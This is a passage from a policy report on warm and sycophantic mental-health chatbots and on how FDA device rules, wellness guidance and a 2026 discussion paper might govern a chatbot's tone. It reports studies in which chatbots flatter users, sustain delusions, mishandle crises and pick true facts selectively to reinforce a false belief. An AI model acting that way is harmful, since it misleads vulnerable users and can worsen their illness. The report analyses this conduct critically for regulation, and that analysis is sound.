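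An experiment by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI points partly the other way. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use GPT-4o through text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. After adjusting for time spent, people with the expressive voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. This is not a clean test of warmth, because the text version was ordinary ChatGPT, which is not cold.

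Participants who chatted for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led them to talk more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people lonelier overall.

Personal conversation may also change whom people want to confide in. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed what appears to be the same four-week experiment. Daily chats shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. In separate experiments, they asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Human and AI partners had the same instruction to be supportive and empathetic.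 Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's, but talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had asked for a human. These are stated preferences, and people who hold them may not see their friends any less.

### Why user ratings are a poor safety measure

Users can rate only what they notice, so someone whom a chatbot has wrongly reassured may give the reply a thumbs-up long before the mistake causes trouble. In the *Science* study, people often described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they did not recognise the flattery they were rewarding.

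Ratings also depend on when a company collects them. In the UK trial, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. At no point did they find the relationship-seeking versions significantly more helpful. Developers commonly train models on preferences from single interactions, when a relationship-seeking manner appeals most. A regulator who accepted high satisfaction scores as evidence of safety could have approved the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

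### Delusions and crises

The most serious reports concern people who lose touch with reality during long conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines about 391,000 messages from 19 people who had been through such episodes, including conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5. The chatbots were highly sycophantic, encouraged users' sense of grandeur, and often responded inappropriately to people in crisis. Conversations in which the chatbots used certain tactics were twice as long as those without them. These users had already come to harm, so their logs can't show how common such harm is, or whether the chatbot started the delusion or went along with an existing one.

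Simulations avoid the problem of selecting people who were harmed, but a simulated user can't become ill. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) reports that models tended to sustain delusions, assist with harmful plans and offer inadequate safety advice in simulated 12-turn conversations. It used a modest number of scenarios, and real conversations often run much longer.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to simulate an ideally rational user, who revises beliefs according to the rules of probability, talking to a chatbot biased towards agreement. In the simulations, the chatbot could produce a spiral even when restricted to true statements, because it could choose which facts to mention. For example, if a user suspects that the neighbours are watching them, the chatbot could mention that one neighbour has a camera and leave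 out that it points at the neighbour's own door. The user becomes more confident and says so, and the chatbot selects another supporting fact. Checking each statement for accuracy would not detect this problem.

### Separating tone from other causes

Changing a chatbot's tone won't fix its mishandling of suicidal messages. When Therabot detected such a message, it offered a button to call the emergency services or a crisis line. A brisk chatbot without that feature could easily be more dangerous in a crisis than a warm one with it. The researchers' concern is supervision rather than style, and Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats their warning that generative AI platforms can endanger users in crisis without clinician oversight.

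Heavy use is harder to separate from tone because an appealing manner can encourage it. In the MIT and OpenAI experiment, people spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. If long use is harmful, an expressive voice could do harm by prolonging it. This is plausible, but neither four-week study tested it, because neither randomised how much people used the chatbot.

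Users' vulnerability also matters, but the trials provide little evidence about the people at greatest risk. The Japanese trial excluded anyone with schizophrenia or severe suicidal thoughts, and the UK trial recruited from the general population and monitored participants throughout. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery influenced people across demographic groups and personality types, so its milder effects are not confined to vulnerable users. None of these studies estimates how much more dangerous a warm chatbot is than a neutral one for someone prone to psychosis, and lawsuits over users' deaths can't provide that estimate either.

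### What a colder chatbot might cost

If a regulator pushed companies towards a colder manner, chatbots might become more accurate but might also lose users. The evidence on accuracy is more direct, because the warmth-training experiment counted errors, though researchers dispute how much of the effect comes from warmth.

The evidence that people would abandon a colder chatbot is weaker. The Japanese trial, which used old software, found a gap of roughly ten percentage points in participation, and the additional participation did not reduce depression. In the UK trial, people gradually came to like the relationship-avoiding versions more, but the sessions were scheduled, so the trial can't show who would have deleted the app at home. Extreme coldness did have a drawback, since 15.8% of people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end felt worse afterwards, compared with no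 more than 3.5% for any other version.

A company that says a warm manner is necessary to keep patients in treatment could test that claim. It would have to offer the same therapeutic content in two tones and compare how many patients stay, how many improve and how often each version misleads them.

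## When do US device rules apply to a health chatbot?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence about a chatbot's tone only if the chatbot is a medical device. Whether it is one depends mainly on the purpose its seller gives it, and much less on how dangerous its replies are. For example, device law covers a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression even if it is harmless, but may not cover one that gives bad advice about antidepressants.

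### The legal test

A product can be a device under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in two main ways, according to FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). Its maker may intend it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body without acting chemically as a drug would. A chatbot sold to treat depression meets the first description, but it is less clear whether a companion chatbot meets the second. At a public hearing in November 2025, Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic illness, asked whether changing a user's emotions or behaviour counts as affecting a bodily function, and described the question as unanswered (FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* transcript, 2025).

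In December 2016 Congress changed the definition of a device to exclude software intended "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle", provided that it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease or condition. Software that offers breathing exercises for everyday stress qualifies for the exclusion, but not if the exercises are sold as a treatment for panic disorder. The exclusion doesn't depend on risk, so a stress-coaching chatbot doesn't become a device merely because it harms users by agreeing with them too readily.

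Both steps depend on the product's intended use. The current text of the federal regulation 21 CFR 801.4, in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), defines this as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling. Officials can infer that intent from what those people say or write, the product's design or composition, or the circumstances of its distribution. They can also consider whether the company knows that people use the product for a purpose it doesn't advertise.

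Even if a product is a device, the FDA may decide not to enforce the rules because the risk is low. This is *enforcement discretion*. Gioia Guerrieri, an FDA psychiatrist, explained it at the FDA hearing with three apps:

- An app that sends daily motivational tips for reducing stress is not a device.
- An app that gives people with a diagnosed anxiety disorder a "skill of the day" to use when they feel anxious is a device, but the FDA does not enforce the requirements.
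- An app that provides computerised behavioural therapy for a psychiatric disorder is a device, and the FDA must review it before sale.

A chatbot could offer the same skill of the day and then discuss it with the user for an hour. Guerrieri's examples don't show whether the FDA would still consider that low risk.

### The wellness policy of January 2026

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), revised on 6 January, gives products another way to avoid device rules. FDA staff do not intend to examine whether a *general wellness product* is a device. To qualify, a product must have only wellness uses and present a low risk to users and other people. The policy is guidance and does not bind the agency or companies.

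Whether device rules apply depends largely on small differences in wording. A company may claim that its product manages stress, promotes relaxation or boosts self-esteem, but not that it "helps treat an anxiety disorder". An app that tracks sleep, work and exercise may, however, claim that these habits "may help living well with anxiety".

The policy's test of risk suits physical products better than conversation. The criteria are whether the product is invasive, whether it is implanted, and whether its technology could endanger people without specific regulatory controls, as a laser could. A chatbot is neither invasive nor implanted, but whether it meets the third criterion is debatable. Under the policy, companies should also consider whether the FDA already regulates products of the same type, and the agency regulates computerised behavioural therapy. None of the policy's nine worked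 examples is a chatbot. The closest is software that plays music to soothe people, which the FDA does not consider a device.

One passage in the FDA's revised guidance denies wellness status to products whose "user interface, or functionality" refers to specific diseases or includes guidance meant to direct medical management. If this applied to chatbots, a coach that discussed a user's depression and advised on medication would lose wellness status, whatever its advertising said. But the passage appears among the rules for products that estimate readings such as blood pressure, and applying it to every product would contradict the permission to mention anxiety. It therefore probably covers only products that estimate such readings. The law firm Covington warns in *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026) that the revision introduces ambiguities.

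### Can a persona be evidence of intended use?

Suppose an app's terms say that it offers wellness support and does not treat any disorder, but its character introduces itself as a therapist, asks how long the user has felt hopeless, and runs weekly sessions with homework for depression. The FDA would have to decide whether the character's behaviour shows that the company intends the app to treat users, despite the disclaimer.

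The regulation allows that conclusion. A greeting the company wrote is one of its own statements. The model's unscripted replies are harder to classify, but they result from a system prompt and training that the company chose, so they are arguably evidence of design. The argument is weaker for characters that amateurs write on character platforms.

The FDA explained its approach in *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (Federal Register, 2021), when it last amended the regulation. Some commenters wanted it to consider only promotional claims. The agency refused because a company could then avoid regulation by making no claims or by adding a false disclaimer. It cited cases in which courts had applied drug law to sellers who labeled their products "incense" or "for research only". In one, the judge told the jury to consider what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended, given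 all the relevant information.

The agency's examples also include suggestive product names, and a stent (a tube that holds a blood vessel open) whose size suits a use other than the one claimed. Calling a character "Therapist" resembles the suggestive name, and training it to deliver a course of therapy resembles the stent. Data & Society, a research institute, similarly argues in its *Comment to the FDA on generative AI-enabled digital mental health medical devices* (2025) that many developers choose wellness or companionship labels to avoid device rules, and that the FDA should consider whether a chatbot looks and acts like therapy.

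The company could reasonably cite an article in The National Law Review, on an earlier version of the regulation, which reports that courts have determined intended use from the manufacturer's claims with very few exceptions. The Federal Register notice states that hardly any court has refused to consider other evidence. Both can be true, because courts may have had little need for other evidence when the claims were clear. The Supreme Court declined to resolve whether such claims are necessary in a tobacco case in 2000.

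The comparison with stents and drugs is also imperfect, because a friend or a coach might ask the same sympathetic questions as a therapist, whereas a stent's size may suit only one use and synthetic marijuana has a known effect on the body. The FDA accepts that claims can matter more when a product has no therapeutic effect of its own, and gives honey as an example. A company could argue that conversation, like honey, becomes medical only when somebody sells it as a cure, but this would be difficult if the company also publicises trials in which its chatbot reduced depression.

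An opinion article in the magazine Reason (2025) objects on policy grounds to treating mental health chatbots as devices. It argues that they are not professional therapy and that device regulation would make useful products more expensive. But a maker can intend a chatbot as treatment even if it is a poor substitute for a therapist.

The chatbot's claimed role and structured treatment are therefore much better evidence of medical intent than its warmth. A character that claims to be a therapist and works through a depression programme is hard to explain as a stress aid, whereas a kind voice also suits a wellness coach. If the FDA treated warmth alone as evidence of medical intent, its device rules would cover many products that do not try to treat anyone.

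No known FDA letter settles when device rules apply to chatbots. The closest is a July 2025 warning letter to Whoop, which makes a wearable fitness tracker. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the FDA considered the tracker's blood pressure estimates inherently diagnostic and relied on the product's design as well as its labelling. The letter therefore supports looking beyond the seller's description of a product. But it became a weaker precedent six months later, when the FDA issued a revised wellness policy that accepts a wrist-worn product that reports blood pressure if its values are validated and its claims relate only to wellness.

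A warning letter from August 2025 suggests that a product's claims matter instead. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *AI Claims — Yay or Oy?*, the FDA objected to a software company's promotional wording, largely its references to AI. The law firm warns that words such as "detect", "predict" or "screen" can bring a product under device rules. More recent letters do not appear to help answer the question, since Covington's *FDA advertising and promotion enforcement activities update* (August 2026) found that two FDA offices responsible for devices had posted none about device advertising in the period it covered.

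The FDA came closest to addressing persona in its summary for the November 2025 hearing, which described "AI therapists" as a new kind of medical device and referred to "therapist/healthcare provider-like chatbots". But both phrases referred to products that offer therapy or diagnosis, and the document states that it is not guidance. It leaves open whether a therapist's manner is enough to make a chatbot a device when the company disclaims treatment.

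### The same sentence in three products

A chatbot might reply to someone who has had a bad week, "That sounds exhausting. What evidence do you have that you're a failure?" Asking for evidence is a standard technique in cognitive behavioural therapy, but a thoughtful friend might also ask the same question.

In a prescription chatbot for depression, the sentence is part of treating a disease, so the healthy-lifestyle exclusion can't apply. The product also matches Guerrieri's example of computerised therapy that needs review. The FDA could ask how the company tested such replies and what happens if the user answers with a suicidal thought (the next section covers the evidence it would want). No such product is on the market with FDA authorisation yet. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a page from an app company, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 authorisations on the agency's list of AI devices in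 September and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition.

Device law probably doesn't regulate the same sentence when it comes from an empathetic coach in a wellness app. If the company promises only to manage stress and boost self-esteem, the software falls within the exclusion, and the FDA won't review what the coach says. The company could lose the exclusion by advertising that the coach treats anxiety disorders. It might also lose it if the coach regularly identified depression and planned changes to users' medication, because the FDA could cite that as evidence of a medical purpose. A single stray reply would be weak evidence, because the purpose that matters is the one the company intended.

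A general-purpose chatbot that also answers questions about recipes and taxes might produce the sentence. Its seller offers it for any use, and the FDA hearing's chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI platforms. A user may ask the chatbot whether to stop an antidepressant, or tell it about plans for self-harm. That danger doesn't by itself give the product a medical purpose, even though a bad answer could do more damage than any of the wellness coach's messages. Other laws may apply, including the state laws on AI therapy and companion chatbots covered in later sections.

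Under the eCFR text, a company's knowledge of how people use its product can count as evidence of the product's intended use. KFF's poll showed that enough people ask AI for mental health advice that no large chatbot company can be unaware of it. A company's intent can't be inferred solely from its knowledge of what health care providers do with a device, but this protection covers only devices already lawfully on the market, so an unauthorised chatbot doesn't have it. Known use is still only one kind of evidence, and the FDA has not publicly used it to bring a general-purpose chatbot under device law.

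Companies can also make a general model more likely to count as a medical device by building a health product around it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to help people understand test results and prepare for appointments, using records they upload. OpenAI's marketing says it is not a diagnostic tool. An article from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2026) argues that such statements are not enough to avoid FDA regulation. This argument is stronger for ChatGPT Health than for ordinary ChatGPT, because the product's name, features and use of medical records all point to health. If another firm buys a general model and sells it as a depression therapist, that firm's purpose counts, even if the model's developer had no medical purpose.

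The regulatory status of medication advice can differ in the same way. The FDA cleared a diabetes app from UpDoc in December 2025, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. A language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates insulin doses under a plan that the patient's doctor sets. In that app, "increase tonight's dose by two units" is an instruction from a regulated device. A general-purpose chatbot could produce the same words without a doctor's plan, a fixed algorithm or FDA review.

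### Hull and Zuckerman on the wellness line

Two psychologists at the FDA hearing disagreed about whether the line between wellness and treatment protects people. Thomas Hull, who leads research at Slingshot AI, argued that existing wellness rules are enough if companies tell users clearly what a product can and cannot do. Slingshot's app Ash, which offers help with stress and relationships, gives users this information before download and during use. It also tells users who ask for a diagnosis that it can't provide one, and directs people in crisis to human help. Hull claimed that adding generative AI to a wellness product in this way does not increase risk, and he asked the FDA to continue its enforcement discretion.

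Hull's evidence was a ten-week study in which 72% of Ash users reported less loneliness. He described no comparison group, and lower loneliness would not show that the app is safe for someone who becomes suicidal. When John Torous, a psychiatrist on the committee, asked how Slingshot separates wellness from medical use, Hull again pointed to user education. He called the app "adjunctive" to other care and not a replacement for it. That description doesn't distinguish the app from a device, because the FDA has cleared most digital treatments for mental illness as additions to usual care.

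Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research and a former therapist, argued that the distinction is faulty. Poor coping skills are common, she said, and a person who has them may suddenly need professional help to avoid spiraling into suicidal thoughts. Such a person can download a wellness app for stress and still be using it when the problem has become an illness. She also doubted that someone who had refused a human therapist would carefully read, understand and remember a warning label.

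Zuckerman gave no figures for how often users deteriorate in this way, but her objection identifies a weakness in the law. An app may remain a wellness product even when the user's condition changes, because the seller's purpose can stay the same. Hull's reminders and referrals could reduce the danger, but only if the chatbot recognises the change and the user acts on the advice. As Zuckerman acknowledged, her own alternative would be difficult to carry out because the FDA lacks the staff to regulate every chatbot and wellness app.

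The boundary between devices and other software remains unsettled. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Paranoid Android* reviews all 116 public comments on the hearing and concludes that the FDA will probably need to define the boundary more clearly. In August 2026 the agency used a discussion paper to ask for views on regulating generative AI devices (FDA, 2026). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the paper's plan to grade devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be, but wants software that falls outside the legal definition of a device to stay outside the framework. Under that approach, the FDA would not assess how a stress-coaching chatbot responds to a user who has become seriously ill unless it found that the company intended the chatbot for medical use.

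## Would the FDA test a chatbot's tone before it reaches patients?

If a therapy chatbot is a medical device, the FDA can demand evidence about its tone, but no FDA rule specifically requires companies to test tone. The company runs the tests and trials, and FDA staff decide whether the results give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. So a review will cover tone only if the company lists it as a risk or a reviewer asks about it.

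### What a company already has to show

The FDA's rules for older therapy software are the best guide to what it would require of a chatbot. One rule, 21 CFR 882.5801, covers computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders, which patients use on prescription alongside a clinician's care. It imposes *special controls*, which are requirements for one type of device on top of the rules for all devices. Pamela Scott, who helps run the FDA team for psychiatric devices, told the agency's hearing on 6 November 2025 that these controls are software verification and validation, hazard analysis, labelling and clinical performance data, according to the FDA transcript. She added that generative AI devices may need further controls.

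The regulation requires clinical data to validate a model of behavioural therapy as the device delivers it. A chatbot delivers therapy through its wording, so a reviewer could reasonably object that a trial of a warm version doesn't validate a blunt one. This problem hardly arises with the products authorised so far, because they contain no AI and a reviewer can in principle read every sentence before sale.

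The FDA typically expects a randomised, double-blind trial, because many psychiatric patients improve on a placebo. According to the FDA summary prepared for the hearing, the control group should use a sham product that matches the real one in ease of use, time spent and everything else except the therapeutic element. Scott asked the advisers what an ideal sham chatbot would be. The answer depends on whether warmth is part of the therapy. If the sham is as warm as the real product, the difference between the groups reflects only the therapeutic content, but if the sham is flat, the difference also includes the effect of the product's friendliness.

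Neither design shows how often a friendly tone misleads patients, which would take a trial of the same therapy in two tones.

Hazard analysis is an easier way to bring tone into the FDA's review. Scott described the process set out in ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. A company identifies hazards and the situations in which they could hurt someone, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and monitors whether the controls work. She gave three examples for therapy chatbots: a missed crisis, a misread medical symptom, and unsuitable content after the chatbot fails to notice that a patient is getting worse. None concerns tone, but hazards from tone can be described in the same format. In the table below, the first row is Scott's and the others are illustrations.

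| Hazard | How it could arise | Possible harm | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed crisis | The chatbot overlooks a suicidal message or responds inadequately | Suicide or physical injury | A plan for escalating the case to human help |
| Agreement with a false belief | A warm chatbot validates a distressed patient who thinks antidepressants are poison | Sudden withdrawal, relapse | Training to correct mistakes kindly, tested with distressed and mistaken users |
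| False authority | A character with a therapist's title gives wrong advice | The patient acts on it without checking | A plain product name, and referral of medication questions to the prescriber |
| Attachment that displaces care | The chatbot claims to miss the patient | The patient avoids other people or postpones treatment | No claims to feelings, and limits on daily use |

Once the company lists tone in the table, it has to estimate how likely the harm is, which requires measuring how often the chatbot agrees with mistaken patients. It also has to check that the control works and doesn't create a new hazard. The accuracy prompt in the FIGS study might create one, because it made replies colder.

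*Human factors testing* examines how people use a device, so that the company can reduce mistakes in using it. The FDA summary defines the user interface as everything a person interacts with, and its examples include unpacking, calibration and changing a battery. In a therapy chatbot, most of the interface is conversation. A tester could show patients a wrong answer in a warm voice and in a neutral one and record how many notice the mistake or contact their doctor. That would measure how much patients rely on the chatbot, which a count of its errors can't show.

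### What speakers told the FDA in November 2025

At the hearing, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed a hypothetical chatbot whose outputs "mimic a conversation with a human therapist". In the scenario, a doctor has diagnosed major depression in an adult who refuses therapy but will try software, so the doctor prescribes the chatbot for the patient to use alone at home.

The existing regulation covers additions to a clinician's treatment, so a real version of the invented chatbot, which would be the patient's only therapy, would not fit neatly under it. It would probably need the *De Novo* route, which the FDA uses for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device with no predecessor on the market. The FDA would then probably write special controls for the new type, which could include tests of tone. The product description gives the chatbot a therapist's manner, but none of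 the FDA's questions were about how human it should sound.

Anthony Becker, a US Navy psychiatrist speaking for himself, named sycophancy and poor awareness of their own uncertainty as the two main weaknesses of these models. In research he described, models often changed their answers when users disputed a factual claim, depending on how strong the rebuttal was. This sometimes improved accuracy because the user was right, so a test that only counts changed answers would penalise a chatbot for accepting a valid correction. Becker, too, linked sycophancy to training on human ratings.

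FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records related points from other speakers, separately from the committee's discussion. Andrew Trister of Verily, a health technology company owned by Alphabet, warned that design features such as sycophantic behaviour can create risks in consumer products. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said models can reinforce harmful beliefs and draw people away from proven treatments. Bradley Karlin, of a federal health research agency, said generative AI tools could encourage engagement without clinical value, a risk for any company that uses time in the app as evidence of success.

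Leo Anthony Celi and Almog Hilel, two speakers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that the FDA require companies to give independent researchers, clinicians and patients technical access to test models and simulate crises. Hilel said their own method uses simulated personas and so needs no real patients' data. Outsiders could also use this access for tone-related accuracy testing. Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, compared oversight to credentialing therapists. Reviewers could read transcripts, including conversations with people trained to play patients, and judge whether the dialogue was therapeutic.

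### Maddox and Jacobson on reminders

The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, asked how often a chatbot should remind users that it is a computer. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work on Therabot, answered that his team had put "bot" in the name and kept a robot avatar on screen throughout.

Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist on the committee, doubted that such signals are enough. He said that *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, is well established, and that users ignore reminders and begin to treat the software as a person. He suggested that instead of adding reminders, regulators could keep algorithms from doing things that belong to humans.

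Jacobson replied that therapeutic alliance underlies all psychotherapy, including digital therapy, so a chatbot can't work well unless the patient develops some rapport with it and trusts it. He considered the bond desirable if the product is well designed and doesn't blur into companionship.

Maddox's doubt has some experimental support, since an AI label did not weaken the effect of flattery in the study by Cheng and colleagues. Jacobson's position has weaker support, because the chatbot trials have not shown that the bond itself helps patients. He also built one of the products that would benefit if regulators accepted the bond as part of treatment. Still, a friendly voice can make a difficult exercise easier to practise, even for a patient who knows that Therabot is software.

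Neither speaker explained how a reviewer would distinguish a therapeutic bond from the bond a user forms with a companion chatbot. One possible sign is whether the bond helps the patient finish the exercises and then need the chatbot less, as a bond that serves treatment should. If attachment grows while symptoms stay the same, the company has built a companion, regardless of how it labels the product.

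### What the committee advised

FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), which reports the committee's advice, lists "unhealthy parasocial relationships through anthropomorphizing the chatbot" among the risks. (A parasocial relationship is a one-sided attachment to someone or something that can't return it.) The concern appears in the discussion of selling a hypothetical product without a prescription and letting it diagnose depression by itself, both of which would leave patients with less supervision.

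The committee agreed that the product should make clear that it is not a human therapist, and that its label should warn against overuse. It also thought automated reminders of the product's role and scope could help, although one member, Maddox, objected.

The summary lists hallucinations, confabulations, data drift and model bias as weaknesses, but doesn't mention sycophancy, tone or empathy. Members may have regarded sycophancy as a form of inaccuracy, but the list gives companies no reason to test whether their chatbots defer to mistaken patients.

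Some of the committee's advice would still help with tone. The committee doubted that waiting lists were suitable controls, and the main limitation of the Therabot trial was that it used one. It wanted new outcome measures alongside existing ones, and analyses that count false negatives, such as crises the chatbot missed. It also asked for research on how engagement relates to symptoms and outcomes, which could show whether a manner that keeps patients talking also helps them recover.

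### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The agency's page on the paper describes it as neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy, and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

The FDA's discussion paper begins by charting risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting itself with or without supervision. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, reports some of the FDA's examples. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while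 advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care is high risk, even though the software only supplies words.

The FDA would judge how directive a reply is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. By the same reasoning, a gentle tone shouldn't either. "Maybe be kind to yourself and skip tonight's tablet" is still advice to skip a dose. The FDA would also judge realistic conversations as a whole, because a chat that starts with general information can become steadily more directive, as Hengesbach's chat with "Therapist" did.

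The chart doesn't account for tone. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the chart's axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, reasoning that more independence means less oversight. But the probability of harm also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong and how readily patients believe it, and a warm manner may affect both. Two versions of a chatbot that give the same kind of advice in different tones would apparently get the same rating. The FDA does consider that patients may be less able than clinicians to check an answer, which would raise the rating for both versions.

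### Which tests could reveal a problem with tone?

The FDA is considering a *competency-based* approach to reviewing devices before sale, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. A company would first run reusable tests on the device outside the clinic, called *benchmarking*, and then confirm its performance in clinical or similar conditions.

According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA would assess the finished device as patients will use it, because prompts, guardrails and the interface can all affect performance. This point matters most for tone because it would stop a company from submitting a general model's good scores and then adding a warm persona, a loophole that the warmth experiments exposed.

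Innolitics lists ten elements of benchmarking, several of which touch on manner:

- Tests of crisis recognition would examine whether the chatbot resists over-reassurance.
- Tests of calibration would treat false confidence on contested or outdated information as a safety failure.
- Tests of communication would cover empathy, coercive language and automation bias.
- Tests of robustness would use paraphrased questions and long conversations.

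Innolitics' list also includes "emotional manipulation", but beside adversarial prompting in a test of whether the chatbot stays within its permitted role. The term therefore probably refers to users who plead with the chatbot to break its rules, not to a chatbot that makes users feel guilty for leaving. The list doesn't include sycophancy, anthropomorphism, or tone as a variable to test. Over-reassurance and automation bias partly overlap with these, but a chatbot can be sycophantic without reassuring anyone, for example by agreeing that a patient's psychiatrist is incompetent.

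The separate tests could also miss the connection between tone and accuracy. A chatbot might score well for empathy with distressed patients and for medical knowledge on plainly worded questions, yet become less accurate when a distressed patient asks the medical question. The FDA could test for this without a new element by requiring companies to add emotion and false beliefs to the knowledge questions. The results would show how often the finished chatbot is wrong, but not whether its tone is the cause. The error rate is enough to decide whether to authorise the chatbot, but the cause matters if the company later wants to change the tone.

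Clinical confirmation could take five forms, some better suited to testing tone than others. The company could test the device on past patients' inputs, run it in a clinic with its outputs hidden, have trained actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge real cases, or conduct a prospective study. Hiding the outputs is of little use for therapy, because what a patient writes next depends on the chatbot's last reply. Actors look more promising because they can repeat the same story while sounding calm, desperate or stubbornly wrong, and can continue long enough for the chatbot to give in. But they can't show whether a real patient would become attached over several months, so the company would need a longer study to test that.

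For open-ended replies, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a typical clinician. Any judge, including a language model, would have to be independent of the company and the model's developer. An independent language model may still fail to detect a bias toward agreeable replies, because training on human preferences may have given it the same bias.

Lenz's more basic objection is that the FDA's paper doesn't discuss how to write design requirements for software whose output varies. Companies derive their pass marks from those requirements. "The chatbot shall be warm" can't serve as a safety requirement, because no one could say what result would fail it. A company could instead require the chatbot to correct a false belief about medication at least 95% of the time, whatever the user's mood, although it would have to justify the figure.

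In December 2025, Data & Society asked the FDA to adapt its rules to devices that act through "open-ended, relational conversation", and argued that everyday use of chatbots complicates how the agency usually assesses benefit, risk and performance after sale.

Companies may wait a long time for firm rules. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and key guidance only years later. In the meantime, policy developed through decisions on individual products. The first FDA requirement on a chatbot's tone could likewise be a condition on one therapy device.

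### Does a new tone make a new device?

A company with a cleared device must go back to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA summary gives the example of selling a prescription device over the counter, which would probably need a new submission even if the software stayed the same. No comparable example settles whether a change in tone would need one. A company could argue that friendlier wording is cosmetic, like a new colour scheme, and record the change only in its own files.

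That argument is weak for any substantial change in manner, since training for warmth and adding a physician persona have each made some models less accurate. Renaming a chatbot from Sam to Alex is unlikely to need review, but turning a coach into a doctor might. The company should test the new version first, because it can't know whether the change is significant until it measures the effect.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA recognises changes to prompts and guardrails as ways a device can evolve. The agency is considering responses ranging from documentation in the company's quality system to authorisation before the change takes effect. It has not said where in that range a change of tone would fall.

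A *predetermined change control plan* offers a middle course. The company describes future changes in its original submission, along with how it will test them, and if the FDA authorises the plan it can make those changes without a new submission. For a depression chatbot, such a plan might work like this:

1. The company states which features of tone it may adjust, such as the amount of reassurance, and which it may not, such as the claimed role.
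2. Before each release, it repeats the authorised version's tests of medication advice and crisis response, with calm, distressed and mistaken users.
3. It releases the new version only if errors stay within a limit agreed in advance.
4. It tells users about the change, monitors conversations, and restores the old version if the limit is exceeded.

A plan to "make the chatbot more engaging" would be too vague, because the FDA looks for specific modifications and boundaries on automatic updates.

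Many changes may not be the device maker's decision. If a therapy product runs on another company's model, an update to that model can change the product's manner overnight, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed ChatGPT's. The FDA asks in its paper how device makers should detect such updates. It also suggests that a model's developer could describe the model in a confidential master file, which the FDA could use when reviewing other companies' products. According to Innolitics, the file could include commitments to give notice of updates, but it would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics' list of suggested contents doesn't mention how the developer trained the model's character.

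### Testing before sale or watching afterwards

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Companies would repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a model update, have independent clinicians read samples of real conversations, and look for declining performance. Clinicians reading whole conversations might well notice flattery that single-question tests miss.

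Innolitics favours the exchange, arguing that a trial captures only one version of a product and can cost enough to bankrupt a company before launch. The consultancy has an interest in the outcome because it sells monitoring work, but its point about versions is sound. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen took the opposite view at the November hearing. According to the FDA minutes, he warned that the agency too often approves products first and evaluates problems later, and he demanded that companies study changes in model behaviour before authorisation.

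Jacobson proposed that developers evaluate each update themselves, with periodic audits, because the FDA could not keep up. Lenz doubts that the agency will accept much uncertainty in practice, since it has been reluctant to under an earlier policy that allowed it.

There is a strong case for some testing of a chatbot's tone before sale. Experiments with simulated users cost less than a clinical trial and expose no patients to harm. Attachment to the chatbot and withdrawal from other people take longer to appear, so monitoring after sale is better suited to finding them.

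### Authorised products and the pilot

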